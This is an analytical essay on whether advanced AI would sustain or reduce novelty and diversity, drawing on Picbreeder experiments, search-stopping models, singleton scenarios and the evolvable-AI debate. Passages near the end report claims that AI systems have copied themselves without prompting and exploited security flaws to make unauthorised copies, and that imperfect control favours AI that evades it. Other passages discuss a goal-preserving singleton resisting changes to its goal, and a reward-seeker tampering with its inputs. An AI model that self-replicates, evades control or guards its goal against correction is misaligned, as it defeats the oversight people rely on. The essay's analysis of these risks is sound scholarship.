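Recent work on elliptic curves shows a more limited kind of novelty. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y<sup>2</sup> = x<sup>3</sup> − 2x + 1. Its rank is roughly the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the others, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Before AI joined the search, people took 18 years to make their last advance on the record, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude then beat that record within days and found curves of rank 30 and 31. In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel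 Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous account on the social network Mathstodon.

In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the race to find curves of higher rank under a headline about AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches made a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006 far more productive. But finding a curve of higher rank is variation, because it improves a known quantity by a known method.

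In all these cases, people had already chosen the question. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) describes a similar case, in which AI pursued a record related to the twin prime conjecture that a person had just set. Success is also unusually easy to recognise in mathematics. A laboratory can run thousands of attempts, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem, and keep the one that passes a check.

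Models do less well where no such check exists. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last weakness could matter most for variety, because if AI systems decide which ideas survive, they may discard good human ideas they would not have produced themselves.

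### AI models in place of Picbreeder's users

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* tests what happens when AI both chooses and judges the images in picture breeding. The study rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures without a set target, and replaced the visitors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images.

In each session, the model saw a sample of 100 pictures from a shared archive and chose one to develop, or started from scratch. It then saw 15 pictures at a time and chose parents for the next generation. After 20 generations, it published one picture with a title. Other copies of the model rated published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings influenced which pictures appeared in later sessions. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran every setting six times.

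They used four measures:

- *Semantic recall* is how close the archive comes to depicting 1,824 common objects.
- *Visual coverage* is how widely the pictures spread out in an embedding of their appearance. The researchers choose 100 pictures that are far apart and find the smallest radius at which circles around them take in the whole archive.
- *Semantic coverage* does the same for short captions that a model writes for the pictures.
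- *Tree balance* is how evenly the lines of descent branch. It is low if most pictures descend from a few favourites.

| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| AI, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| AI, 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
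| AI, 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| AI, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

In the standard setting, the AI archive was hardly more varied than one produced by chance, although its pictures looked more like recognisable objects. The model kept returning to the same parent pictures and concepts, such as foxes and fishbones, and published dozens of slight variations on them. People made larger leaps. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car, while the AI reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

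Giving the model more of its session history didn't reliably help. When it had access to its previous ten turns, it produced large numbers of near-photographic soda-can lids. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), an interactive account of the study, shows a list of top-rated pictures from one such run, and every one is a can lid with the maximum rating of 5. The raters were copies of the same model, so their ratings reinforced its existing preferences.

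Some of this return to familiar concepts may come from the agents' instructions. The technical paper shows that each agent was told its goal was to evolve pictures resembling familiar real-world objects, although Sakana AI's announcement of the study (2026) says that the agents had no target image and no explicit definition of progress. Picbreeder's human visitors, by contrast, could pursue whatever they liked.

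Giving the agents varied personalities produced the largest gains. Another model wrote up to 1,000 character traits, such as acting like a bored teenager or liking the texture of feathers, and each session used one at random. With only ten traits, each agent settled into its own part of the archive. One seeking the colour of terracotta filled its part with nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 traits, the sample an agent saw was less likely to include its favourite kind of picture, so it probably had to start from something unfamiliar. Semantic coverage then slightly exceeded that of the human archive.

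That apparent match is partly misleading, because 10% to 20% of the pictures in these archives were dense, uninterpretable patterns. These scored very well for semantic coverage because the model's captions for them varied so widely. Visual coverage also remained below the human level. The researchers consider the human archive more evocative and refined, but don't know which ability the agents lack. Sakana AI suggests that people are better at recognising a lucky accident and pursuing it.

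### Strong discoveries and low variety

AI can produce outstanding discoveries while reducing the variety of a population's ideas, because a discovery requires only one successful attempt, whereas variety depends on how much all the attempts differ. Ten thousand agents with similar habits may solve a problem that nobody else could, if those habits include one promising approach, but they would also tend to miss the same alternatives.

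Findings about present models are weak evidence about later ones. Answers depend on the instructions as well as the model. In Azad and Baten's tests, using varied personas raised the diversity ratio in eight of nine cases. Developers could also train models differently, for example by rewarding unusual answers that are as good as typical ones. Future systems may learn more from their own experiments and less from human text, so overlapping training data would matter less.

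However, greater capability alone may not solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the within-model similarity measurement on 15 newer models and got an average of 0.805, in line with the original study. In the Picbreeder experiment, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushrooms.

The existing studies also can't show how small losses of variety would add up over decades. Most measure a single task or a short series of sessions, with models that don't change during the test. In an AI-dominated future, each generation of systems might learn from the previous one's output and decide which ideas to keep. That could turn a small bias into a permanent loss of variety, but competition between systems or a deliberate search for alternatives could correct the bias.

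## Would a single dominant superintelligence stop producing novelty?

An optimiser has reason to keep variety as a hedge while it is uncertain, but that reason would weaken as a single dominant superintelligence learned more. Whether novelty would then end depends partly on where we look for it, because a superintelligence could produce new kinds of things both in the science and engineering it uses to reach its goal and in what it finally builds.

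A singleton could be highly inventive for a time about how to achieve its goal and still build almost nothing new. For example, a singleton whose goal is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible might have to invent new mining machines, new spacecraft and perhaps new physics. Many of these would be innovations in the sense of Banzhaf and colleagues, but the finished universe would contain only cubes and the machinery for making them. The cubes come from *Losing the Future*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

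### Why novelty might end

An agent that judges every plan by its present goal will give a low score to any plan that changes that goal. If the cube-maker came to prefer spheres, it would make fewer cubes, so it has reason to prevent the change. It can still improve its methods without changing its goal.

A singleton also has no rival to force it to adapt. In Avida, digital hosts became more complex when their parasites could evolve in response to them. A singleton could set itself new problems instead, but it has reason to do so only if solving them serves its goal.

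A dominant superintelligence might still meet an alien civilisation, but *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about humanity's long-term prospects, suggests that this would not restart a technological arms race. The essay claims, without much argument, that a superintelligence would reach technological maturity, the point at which little useful technology is left to invent, long before it had settled the parts of the universe it can reach. Two such civilisations would then have equally good technology when they met. If this is right, most new technology would appear in a short early period, and the much longer expansion would reuse it.

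Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that a digital mind can be copied exactly, including its memories. Once a singleton has one excellent engineer, it can run a million copies without training anyone else. Exact copying also avoids the errors that produce variation in biology. Genewein and colleagues think a society of superintelligences might consist of huge groups of nearly identical agents that constantly share what they learn. They also describe the opposite possibility, a market of extremely varied specialists, and don't say which is more likely.

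### When more search stops paying

Even a tireless inventor should stop looking for a better design once the expected improvement is worth less than the search. Suppose the scores of possible designs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and finding and testing each new design costs *c*. If the best design so far scores *z*, the next one beats it with probability 1 − *z*, and by (1 − *z*)/2 on average. Another attempt is therefore worth (1 − *z*)<sup>2</sup>/2. This falls to *c* when

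*z* = 1 − √(2*c*)

If each attempt subtracts 0.005 from the searcher's net score, the searcher should stop at the first design that scores above 0.9. One design in ten does, so the search takes 10 attempts on average. If the deduction is a hundred times smaller, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the search takes 100 attempts on average, which is ten times as many but still finite.

A singleton might search for longer because it plans to use the result on a huge scale. If it will build a billion copies, an improvement is worth a billion times as much, which has the same effect as dividing the resources each attempt uses by a billion. The average search then takes about 316,000 attempts, after which the singleton builds a billion copies of one design.

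If attempts use no resources, the search never has to stop, but improvements become rare. The expected number of record-breaking designs in *n* attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is about 14 for the first million attempts. The next trillion attempts add only about 14 more.

In practice, options differ in how promising and how uncertain they are. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) proved that the best strategy is still a simple threshold rule. An option's reservation price is the best score so far at which a searcher would be indifferent between trying that option and stopping. The searcher tries the options with the highest reservation prices first, and stops when its best result exceeds the reservation price of every untried option.

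This rule favours long shots. Suppose trying any option costs 0.05. A safe option gives 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its reservation price is 0.7. A long shot has a 10% chance of giving 2 and otherwise gives nothing, so its reservation price is 1.5. The searcher should try the long shot first, although its average result is 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the safe option. A well-run singleton might therefore try many strange ideas early on, and an observer could infer little from this about how inventive it would be later.

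### Discoveries that add options

These calculations assume that the options exist from the start. But a discovery can make new options possible, as the steam engine did for transport. Suppose each attempt also has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. After the first breakthrough, new designs score between 1 and 2, after the second they score between 2 and 3, and so on. If each attempt subtracts 0.005 from the searcher's score, a breakthrough takes 100 attempts on average and subtracts 0.5, but raises the achievable score by 1. The searcher always gains by waiting for another breakthrough, so it should never stop searching. In practice, it could build with its current best design while it searches.

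This result depends on each breakthrough adding more than the search for it uses up. If the probability of a breakthrough were 0.1% per attempt, finding each one would use up 5 on average and add only 1, so the search would end. It would also end if each breakthrough took twice as many attempts as the one before. The first would use up 0.5, the second 1 and the third 2, so the third would use up more than it added.

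Research seems to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They expect AI to offset this for some time, since increasing the number of artificial researchers 18-fold could take hours or weeks. That is a good reason to expect rapid progress at first, but the number of artificial researchers could not keep up for long if the effort required doubled with every breakthrough. The hundredth breakthrough from now would then take about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much effort as the next one.

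The new options also have to be better by the singleton's own standard. A discovery that made a thousand new art forms possible would add nothing to the cube-maker's score. Endless discovery is therefore possible in this model, but only if there are always more breakthroughs to find with a reasonable amount of resources, and what they make possible continues to have value under the singleton's goal.

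### How AI could make a goal permanent

A fixed goal matters less if it soon changes by accident. Human regimes have changed because rulers died, successors had other values, officials rebelled or foreign powers invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. A regime could store a detailed description of its values without loss and use AI systems to carry it out. It could also store whole minds and consult them when later officials disagreed about what the founders meant. They think such institutions could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years, provided their creators can make AI reliably pursue the intended values.

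The storage part of this argument is strong. Suppose a singleton keeps 11 copies of a trillion-bit file and compares them once a year, correcting any bit that disagrees with the majority. A lasting error occurs only if at least six of the 11 copies of a bit flip in the same year. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, the chance of even one lasting error in the whole file over a trillion years is about one in two billion.

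This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a software fault or sabotage could change all of them at once. A goal can also become hard to apply even if the file storing it never changes. For example, it is unclear how a goal of protecting "people" applies to a mind that divides into a thousand copies and later merges them again. The founders' stored minds could rule on such cases, but they might need concepts the founders never had. Exact storage therefore makes lock-in much easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a goal will mean the same thing in a very different world.

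### Must a superintelligence be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superintelligence can't stagnate. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. A superhuman AI, by definition, outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, so they conclude that it must be capable of open-ended invention too. They add that a model trained on a fixed collection of data can't provide endless novelty, because an observer could eventually learn everything about that collection. A superintelligence would need to form new explanations, test them against evidence and build on the results.

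This is a good argument that a superintelligence must be capable of open-ended invention, provided that the definition of superintelligence includes such invention among its tasks. But it doesn't show that a superintelligence would keep inventing, because a system can stop using an ability it still has.

Hughes and colleagues' own distinction between finite and infinite open-endedness shows this gap. A system is *finitely* open-ended if it stops producing novelty after some time horizon, and *infinitely* open-ended if it never stops. Their argument supports the finite kind, with a horizon that could be a month or a million years. AdA's horizon was about a month, even though its simulated world offered 25 billion task variations. Hughes and colleagues attribute this limit to how rich the tasks were and the size of the agent's neural network. They expect POET, which evolves obstacle courses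 for walkers, to plateau once the walkers can cross every possible terrain.

They also say that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. A singleton with a fixed goal would be such a system, so there is less reason to assume that it would stay inventive.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, say that Genewein and colleagues equate superintelligence with super-creativity. The current version of Genewein and colleagues' paper, *From AGI to ASI*, only asks whether superintelligence is super-creative. It uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and transforming that space. Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements so far in the first two categories, including new proofs and a famous surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo.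 They suggest that superintelligence may require the third. As an example, they quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asks whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could have come up with general relativity.

Passing that test would demonstrate profound creativity, but it would not show that another equally important theory remained to be found. Physics might have a final set of laws, and a singleton that found them would have completed that part of science. Genewein and colleagues also note that the value of art depends on artists, audiences and critics who respond to one another. A singleton that needed no audience might have no reason to transform music, even if it had already transformed physics.

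Genewein and colleagues also discuss a contrary possibility, the abstraction barrier. AI trained mostly on human ideas may be good at recombining them but unable to form basic new concepts from observation. A model trained only on science from before Newton, for example, might never reach relativity. If so, a singleton could run out of new means much earlier, although they think large groups of AIs might still become superintelligent.

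### Systems that revise their own concepts and tests

Cao and Yang argue that to cross that barrier, open-ended AI must create new concepts and new ways of judging whether those concepts are worth keeping. To be useful, a concept must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition. It must also make some problems solvable that were previously out of reach with the same search effort.

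To illustrate the first condition, suppose a concept takes 200 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 50 symbols to 40. Over 100 problems, the total length, including the definition, falls from 5,000 symbols to 4,200, but over 10 problems it rises from 500 to 600. A system that expects many new problems therefore has more reason to invent concepts than a singleton that has nearly finished its work.

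The second requirement is new ways of judging, because a concept may turn out to be useful only for problems that nobody can yet state. Entropy, for instance, became valuable through later theories and technologies. Cao and Yang therefore want AI to revise its tests as its concepts grow, and to keep some apparently useless ideas for later. They place AI systems on a four-level scale of autonomy in innovation and find that no current system clearly reaches the top level, where a system revises both its concepts and its tests.

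A singleton at that level could go through many scientific revolutions. But Cao and Yang's framework describes progress towards a target. It adds up the remaining gap between the system's state and the target over a finite number of steps, with new questions and standards appearing "until the target is achieved". They also allow the target to change, which could keep the process going. A singleton that protects its goal would prevent that change, though it could still let its lesser tests evolve.

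A singleton might even restrict how freely its own tests evolve, because it would have reason to fear that they might gradually replace its goal. In Eurisko, an early AI program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, some rules gained credit without being useful. Restricting the tests could also limit the concepts the singleton could discover.

*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of AI discovery, notes that a system can produce only results to which it assigns some probability. If human guidance gives some probability to a valid result that previously had none, the system can reach more discoveries. But it will find that result only if the probability is high enough and there is a reliable way to check it.

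The theorem is correct but gives little indication of how serious the limit is. Ordinary language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice some discoveries are extremely unlikely for them rather than impossible. Experiments could also point a system towards results it would not otherwise consider. A singleton that ignored or eliminated people would lose them as a source of new possibilities, but it could still learn from nature.

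### How the goal changes the outcome

The arguments for open-endedness all leave the choice of goal open, and that choice matters more than intelligence for what a singleton finally builds.

| Goal | Example | New means | New kinds of things built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Prove one theorem | Until the goal is secure | Few |
| Insatiable but uniform | Make as many cubes as possible | Possibly for a very long time | Almost none |
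| Valuing variety | Create many different forms of life | For as long as they add variety | Many, if the measure of variety is good |
| Open to revision | Do what people would endorse after further reflection | For as long as revision continues | Possibly many |

A singleton with a satiable goal might not stop early. Once it had proved its theorem, it might keep checking the proof and building defences to raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, but its inventions would then mostly serve security. A singleton that seeks a reward signal might also stagnate by altering its own inputs so that it always appears to get the maximum reward, which Genewein and colleagues call a delusion box.

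A superintelligence with an insatiable goal can keep searching for better methods for much longer. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. If the cube-maker could use them all, a method that made one part in a billion more cubes from the same matter would yield as many extra cubes as four more galaxies would. Tiny improvements could therefore justify enormous research projects, but they would all lead to more cubes.

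Even a singleton with a uniform goal might leave room for others. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI that cared even slightly about humanity could keep it alive and well using only a tiny share of the available resources. Human culture might then keep producing novelty in one small part of a mostly uniform universe, though with a permanent limit on its growth. This depends entirely on the AI caring at least slightly about humanity, which current training may or may not produce.

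How well a goal of producing variety works depends on its definition of variety. If two cubes count as different when they have different serial numbers, the singleton can fill the universe with numbered cubes. If their patterns have to differ, it can engrave them with random noise. Researchers face the same problems with Hintze's walkers and the endlessly growing bit strings, but a superintelligence would be searching hard for the easiest way to score well.

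One proposal is to reward knowledge instead. A *knowledge-seeking* agent chooses the actions it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the world. Genewein and colleagues consider this goal attractive because the agent loses interest in a delusion box once it understands how the box works, avoids irreversible changes, and doesn't stagnate.

The claim about stagnation is plausible as long as the agent still has something to learn about the world. But it could keep learning worthless facts forever, like the gambler in Zhu and Van Roy's example. A knowledge-seeker might also prefer observing to building. It would probably keep other living things around as sources of information, which is different from caring how their lives go.

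A singleton that is open to revising its goals avoids the most direct cause of stagnation, a goal that never changes. This doesn't guarantee lasting novelty, because the revisions can end. A parliament that can amend any law can also abolish its power to amend them. Similarly, further reflection might convince a singleton that one arrangement was best, and it would then see no reason to keep revising its goals.

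### Boredom and interestingness

Yudkowsky and Soares think that most superintelligences, unlike a person, would not want to do something else after making a trillion cubes, because they probably wouldn't experience boredom unless they inherited it from humanity or something like it. In their view, the main reason to expect minds in the distant future to have any particular feature is that something wants them to have it.

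Yudkowsky developed this argument in essays from 2008 and 2009. A rational agent explores while it expects to learn something useful, then repeats the best action it has found, much as in the stopping example. Humans, by contrast, tire of a favourite meal even when they are sure nothing on the menu is better. In *Value Is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except boredom and spends the rest of time replaying a single perfected experience.

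In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky adds that superficial changes are not enough to make life worth living and that new experiences should also teach something. Someone who has learned a general method for solving a Rubik's Cube gains little from another scrambled cube. Minds may have to grow to keep finding challenges that are really new to them. A singleton could fully understand this claim about value without acting on it.

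Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes the feeling of boredom from the objective interestingness of a life. Advanced technology could remove the feeling, so that someone remained fascinated forever by a monotonous activity. Technology can't settle whether such a life would lack something important, because that is a question about value. Bostrom also considers whether interesting things could run out. Each of the most fundamental discoveries can be made only once, so a civilisation that needed discoveries of that importance might exhaust them. A civilisation that valued smaller things, such as friendships, games and local history, could keep finding interesting things for much longer.

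Giving a singleton the goal of preventing boredom would be a poor way to protect novelty, because the easiest solution might be to alter people so that nothing bored them. The singleton would have to value new activities and creations for their own sake.

### Would distance force divergence?

A singleton spread across many stars could not coordinate everything from one place, so local AIs would have to make most decisions themselves. The nearest star to the Sun is over four light-years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take more than eight years. Across the Milky Way, the same exchange would take up to about 200,000 years.

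Exact copies of one AI need not become different just because they are far apart. In Zion and colleagues' experiment, separate populations of starved bacteria largely evolved the same mutations. AI copies with the same goal, working under the same laws of physics, would have even more reason to arrive at the same solutions. A colony near a dim star might build different power stations from one near a bright star, but once engineers have adapted the designs to each type of star, there may be no further novelty.

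The colonies' differences would last only if their goals diverged. Error correction makes accidental changes to a stored goal very unlikely, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that well-coordinated AIs could prevent unwanted changes in their descendants at any distance. Changes in how colonies interpret their goals are a more serious possibility. Two colonies could each develop new concepts for centuries before hearing from the other, and might come to understand the same words differently. A singleton could reduce this risk by making colonies wait for approval before adopting new concepts, but this would make discovery much slower.

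AIs in the same galaxy cluster could communicate for trillions of years because gravity holds the cluster together, but the expansion of the universe would eventually carry different clusters too far apart for any signal to pass between them. If the AIs in different clusters had developed different goals by then, nobody could reconcile them. This would preserve diversity but not necessarily produce more novelty, since the AIs in each cluster could repeat a different design forever.

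## Would many competing AIs keep diversifying or grow alike?

Competing AIs might keep inventing because each would have rivals, which a singleton lacks. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) agrees that complexity could keep growing under competition, but argues that everything people value might disappear at the same time.

### Complexity with nobody to benefit

In Bostrom's first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, some people have uploaded themselves, so computers run detailed copies of their brains. Engineers then learn to split minds into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. An upload can hire a better arithmetic module than its own, then a better language module, and finally an executive module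 that makes its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious.

In the all-work-and-no-fun scenario, the workers stay conscious, but humour, art, friendship and play no longer help them compete. Selection favours workers who give these up for endless drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

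The outsourcing scenario seems to leave more room for diversity than the drudgery scenario. In the outsourcing scenario, Bostrom sees possible niches for single modules, vast colonies of modules, and minds as complex as ours but with quite different designs. A biologist could find plenty of innovation there, and perhaps emergence. The drudgery scenario looks more like a plateau, because improving a known quantity by ever smaller amounts is only variation.

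Fast copying makes both scenarios worse. Bostrom estimates that a population of uploads could double in days, far faster than any economy grows, so average income would fall until few could afford more copies. A population that close to subsistence could afford few unprofitable experiments, and the stepping stones to new discoveries often look unprofitable at first.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as costly signals like the peacock's tail, because many displays in nature serve sexual selection and uploads would not need sex to reproduce. Uploads could also hire auditors to certify their abilities, which would use fewer resources than writing poetry. And some costly signals, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving.

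Less efficient agents might die out, or they might survive with a shrinking share of the world. Suppose one kind of agent grows by 1% a year and its competitors by 2%, starting from equal numbers. After 1,000 years, the slower kind has grown about 21,000-fold but makes up only about one in 19,000 of all agents. Bostrom counts even this as a disaster, because the faster kind would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

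Bostrom concludes that if evolution tends this way, only a singleton could prevent it. A single country could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious, playful minds, but it would then lose ground to countries that didn't. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could adopt such a policy without losing ground, and Bostrom says it could still allow novelty and experimentation. He also warns that creating one increases the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

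The argument is conditional, since Bostrom sees no strong reason to think that what people value will or won't be competitive. The claim that only a singleton could help seems too strong. If defence were much easier than attack, a local power could protect an inefficient way of life indefinitely, although it would still lose the race for unclaimed territory.

### Domesticated or wild?

Bostrom assumes that uploads or AIs already reproduce and compete freely. In 2026, researchers debated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) how close AI is to that point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, started the exchange in April with a paper on evolvable AI. They define this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and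 control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as in Tierra, and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in an ecosystem, because even very simple self-copying programs have evolved them.

They also think that selective breeding of AI could turn into an ecosystem. Farmers bred cattle for traits that didn't affect human control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, imperfect control then favours AI that evades it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Szathmáry warns there that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans in a new major evolutionary transition.

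The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that today's AI is domesticated. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem, selects its agents by their performance on coding tests that people chose. Boudry and Simon Friederich had developed the comparison with domestication in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that superintelligent AIs that went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

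Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare, catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders selected for outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. This shows that such breeding can work, but it doesn't address rare, catastrophic failures, because one bad dog can do only limited harm.

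Both sides want to keep self-replicating AI out of the wild, so they disagree mainly about how near the danger is. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) notes that regulators would need measurable thresholds to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls.

In the ecosystem scenario, feral AIs might produce more new kinds of things than domesticated ones, at least for a while. Tierra produced the most novelty while hosts, parasites and hyper-parasites were adapting to one another. Boudry expects feral AIs and their hunters to end up in a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But Tierra's burst of novelty ended. Müller and colleagues also expect an efficient self-replicator to divert resources that people need, which would threaten human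 culture as a source of variety.

In the domestication scenario, variety depends on what the breeders want. Boudry argues that many users with different preferences make it less likely that AIs will converge on one type, just as thousands of breeders produced very different dogs. The analogy is reasonable, but dog breeders wanted different dogs and kept their breeds apart, while AI developers compete for many of the same customers and their models already behave alike in many ways. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) cites a companion study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. Although three different companies built these models, their errors had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

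Judging AI by outward behaviour could also preserve hidden differences, like those between the two networks that drew the same Picbreeder skull. Müller and colleagues fear such differences because some may cause rare failures.

### One individual made of humans and AI

A major transition could also include people. In a 2025 PNAS article, excerpted in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI may come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on them as a unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* lists early signs, such as AI influencing whom people choose as partners and people increasingly relying on it for memory and decisions. Eventually, humans might provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information.

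Such a partnership would be a new kind of individual, which Banzhaf and colleagues would count as emergence. Whether it led to further diversity would depend on how people inherited their AI. In Rainey's earlier *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, children receive devices with copies of their parents' algorithms. A million families could then have a million slowly diverging AI lineages. If everyone used one central AI instead, the AI half of every partnership would be the same, and selection between families could act only on the human half.

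Partners might also lose abilities they no longer needed, as bacteria did when they began living permanently inside larger cells. But partners can reproduce as a unit without thinking as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats what would make a human and an AI a single *cognitive* individual as a separate question. People in such partnerships might therefore keep having different ideas.

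### What makes competitors alike

In the simplest ecological models, types cannot coexist indefinitely if they outnumber the resources that limit them, a result called competitive exclusion. AIs would need chips, electricity, land and other resources, but they could sell one to buy another, so they would partly be competing for a single resource, money. They could also compete everywhere at once, because software can move around the world in seconds. In Hash Chemistry, competition across the whole grid usually let one type take over.

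Copying a successful rival also reduces variety, but how much depends on what the competitors copy. If everyone replaces their own AI with the winner, everything distinctive about the losers disappears, whereas copying only the winner's best component lets the rest of each system stay different. Bacteria copy in this second way when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that AI might likewise find and incorporate code it needs to survive. AIs could copy either way, and copying a whole system may be easier than fitting a foreign part into an existing one.

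Economies of scale favor companies that are already large. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $10. A company with 100 million users spends $20 per user in total, while one with 10 million users spends $110. The smaller company needs a much better product to survive, so a new design may disappear before anyone has improved it.

Common standards have a more mixed effect. Ten incompatible standards need 45 translators, one for each pair, which is a good reason to settle on one. But a shared standard can also let modules be combined in more ways. If a mind needs ten modules and each comes in five compatible versions, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 million, possible minds. Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's observation that AI services increasingly combine many specialised models, so this kind of mixing may already be happening. However, the standard becomes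 harder to change as more modules depend on it, and minds that need a different kind of connection may never appear.

The history of AI design shows both convergence and specialisation. Spiro counted 125 named AI architectures from 2012 to 2024 and found that they spread through six fields, starting with computer vision. Spiro also found 14 features that researchers had invented independently three to five times each. One was attention, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. When Spiro counted only inventions from different fields with no authors in common, attention still had four separate origins. But people in different fields can read the same papers, so these inventions may be less independent than they look.

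Spiro also fitted an S-shaped curve to the total number of architectures and estimated a limit of about 142, which would mean that 88% had already appeared. This is weak evidence of a real limit, because a curve fitted to past designs can't predict new basic ideas. The largest bursts of new designs, in 2017 and 2021, followed such ideas, including the Transformer.

### What keeps competitors different

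Trade-offs can create niches for specialised AIs, as they do for organisms. A power station controller that has to respond within a millisecond can't be an enormous model that takes an hour to produce an answer. But if one general-purpose AI can do most jobs as well as a specialist, those jobs no longer provide separate niches. More capable AI could reduce the number of niches, unless the AIs also create new kinds of work.

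Parasites and attackers can protect rare designs, because an attack on a common design reaches more victims. Suppose there are two designs, A and B, and *f* is A's share of the population. Let A's growth advantage over B in each generation be

*d* + 0.1(0.5 − *f*),

where *d* is A's advantage when both designs are equally common. If *d* is 0.01, A stops gaining when it reaches 60% of the population, and B survives although it is slightly worse. If *d* is 0.06, A keeps an advantage even when it is almost universal, so B disappears. This kind of frequency-dependent selection preserves alternatives only if their disadvantage is small. It also fails if both designs contain the same vulnerable component, since a single attack can then hit both.

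Variety can also protect against shared shocks, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Competitors may also reach the same result by different routes. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), short programs evolved in separate niches with limited exchange between them. For a given task, the niche whose programs seeded the solution differed from run to run. The researchers caution that their ancestry tracing doesn't identify which niche supplied the code that solved the task, so this is evidence of varied histories rather than varied solutions.

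### Fighting programs that came to behave alike

Arms races keep competitors changing, but not necessarily in different directions. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a block of computer memory, typically 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. One tactic is to scatter instructions that crash any program that executes them.

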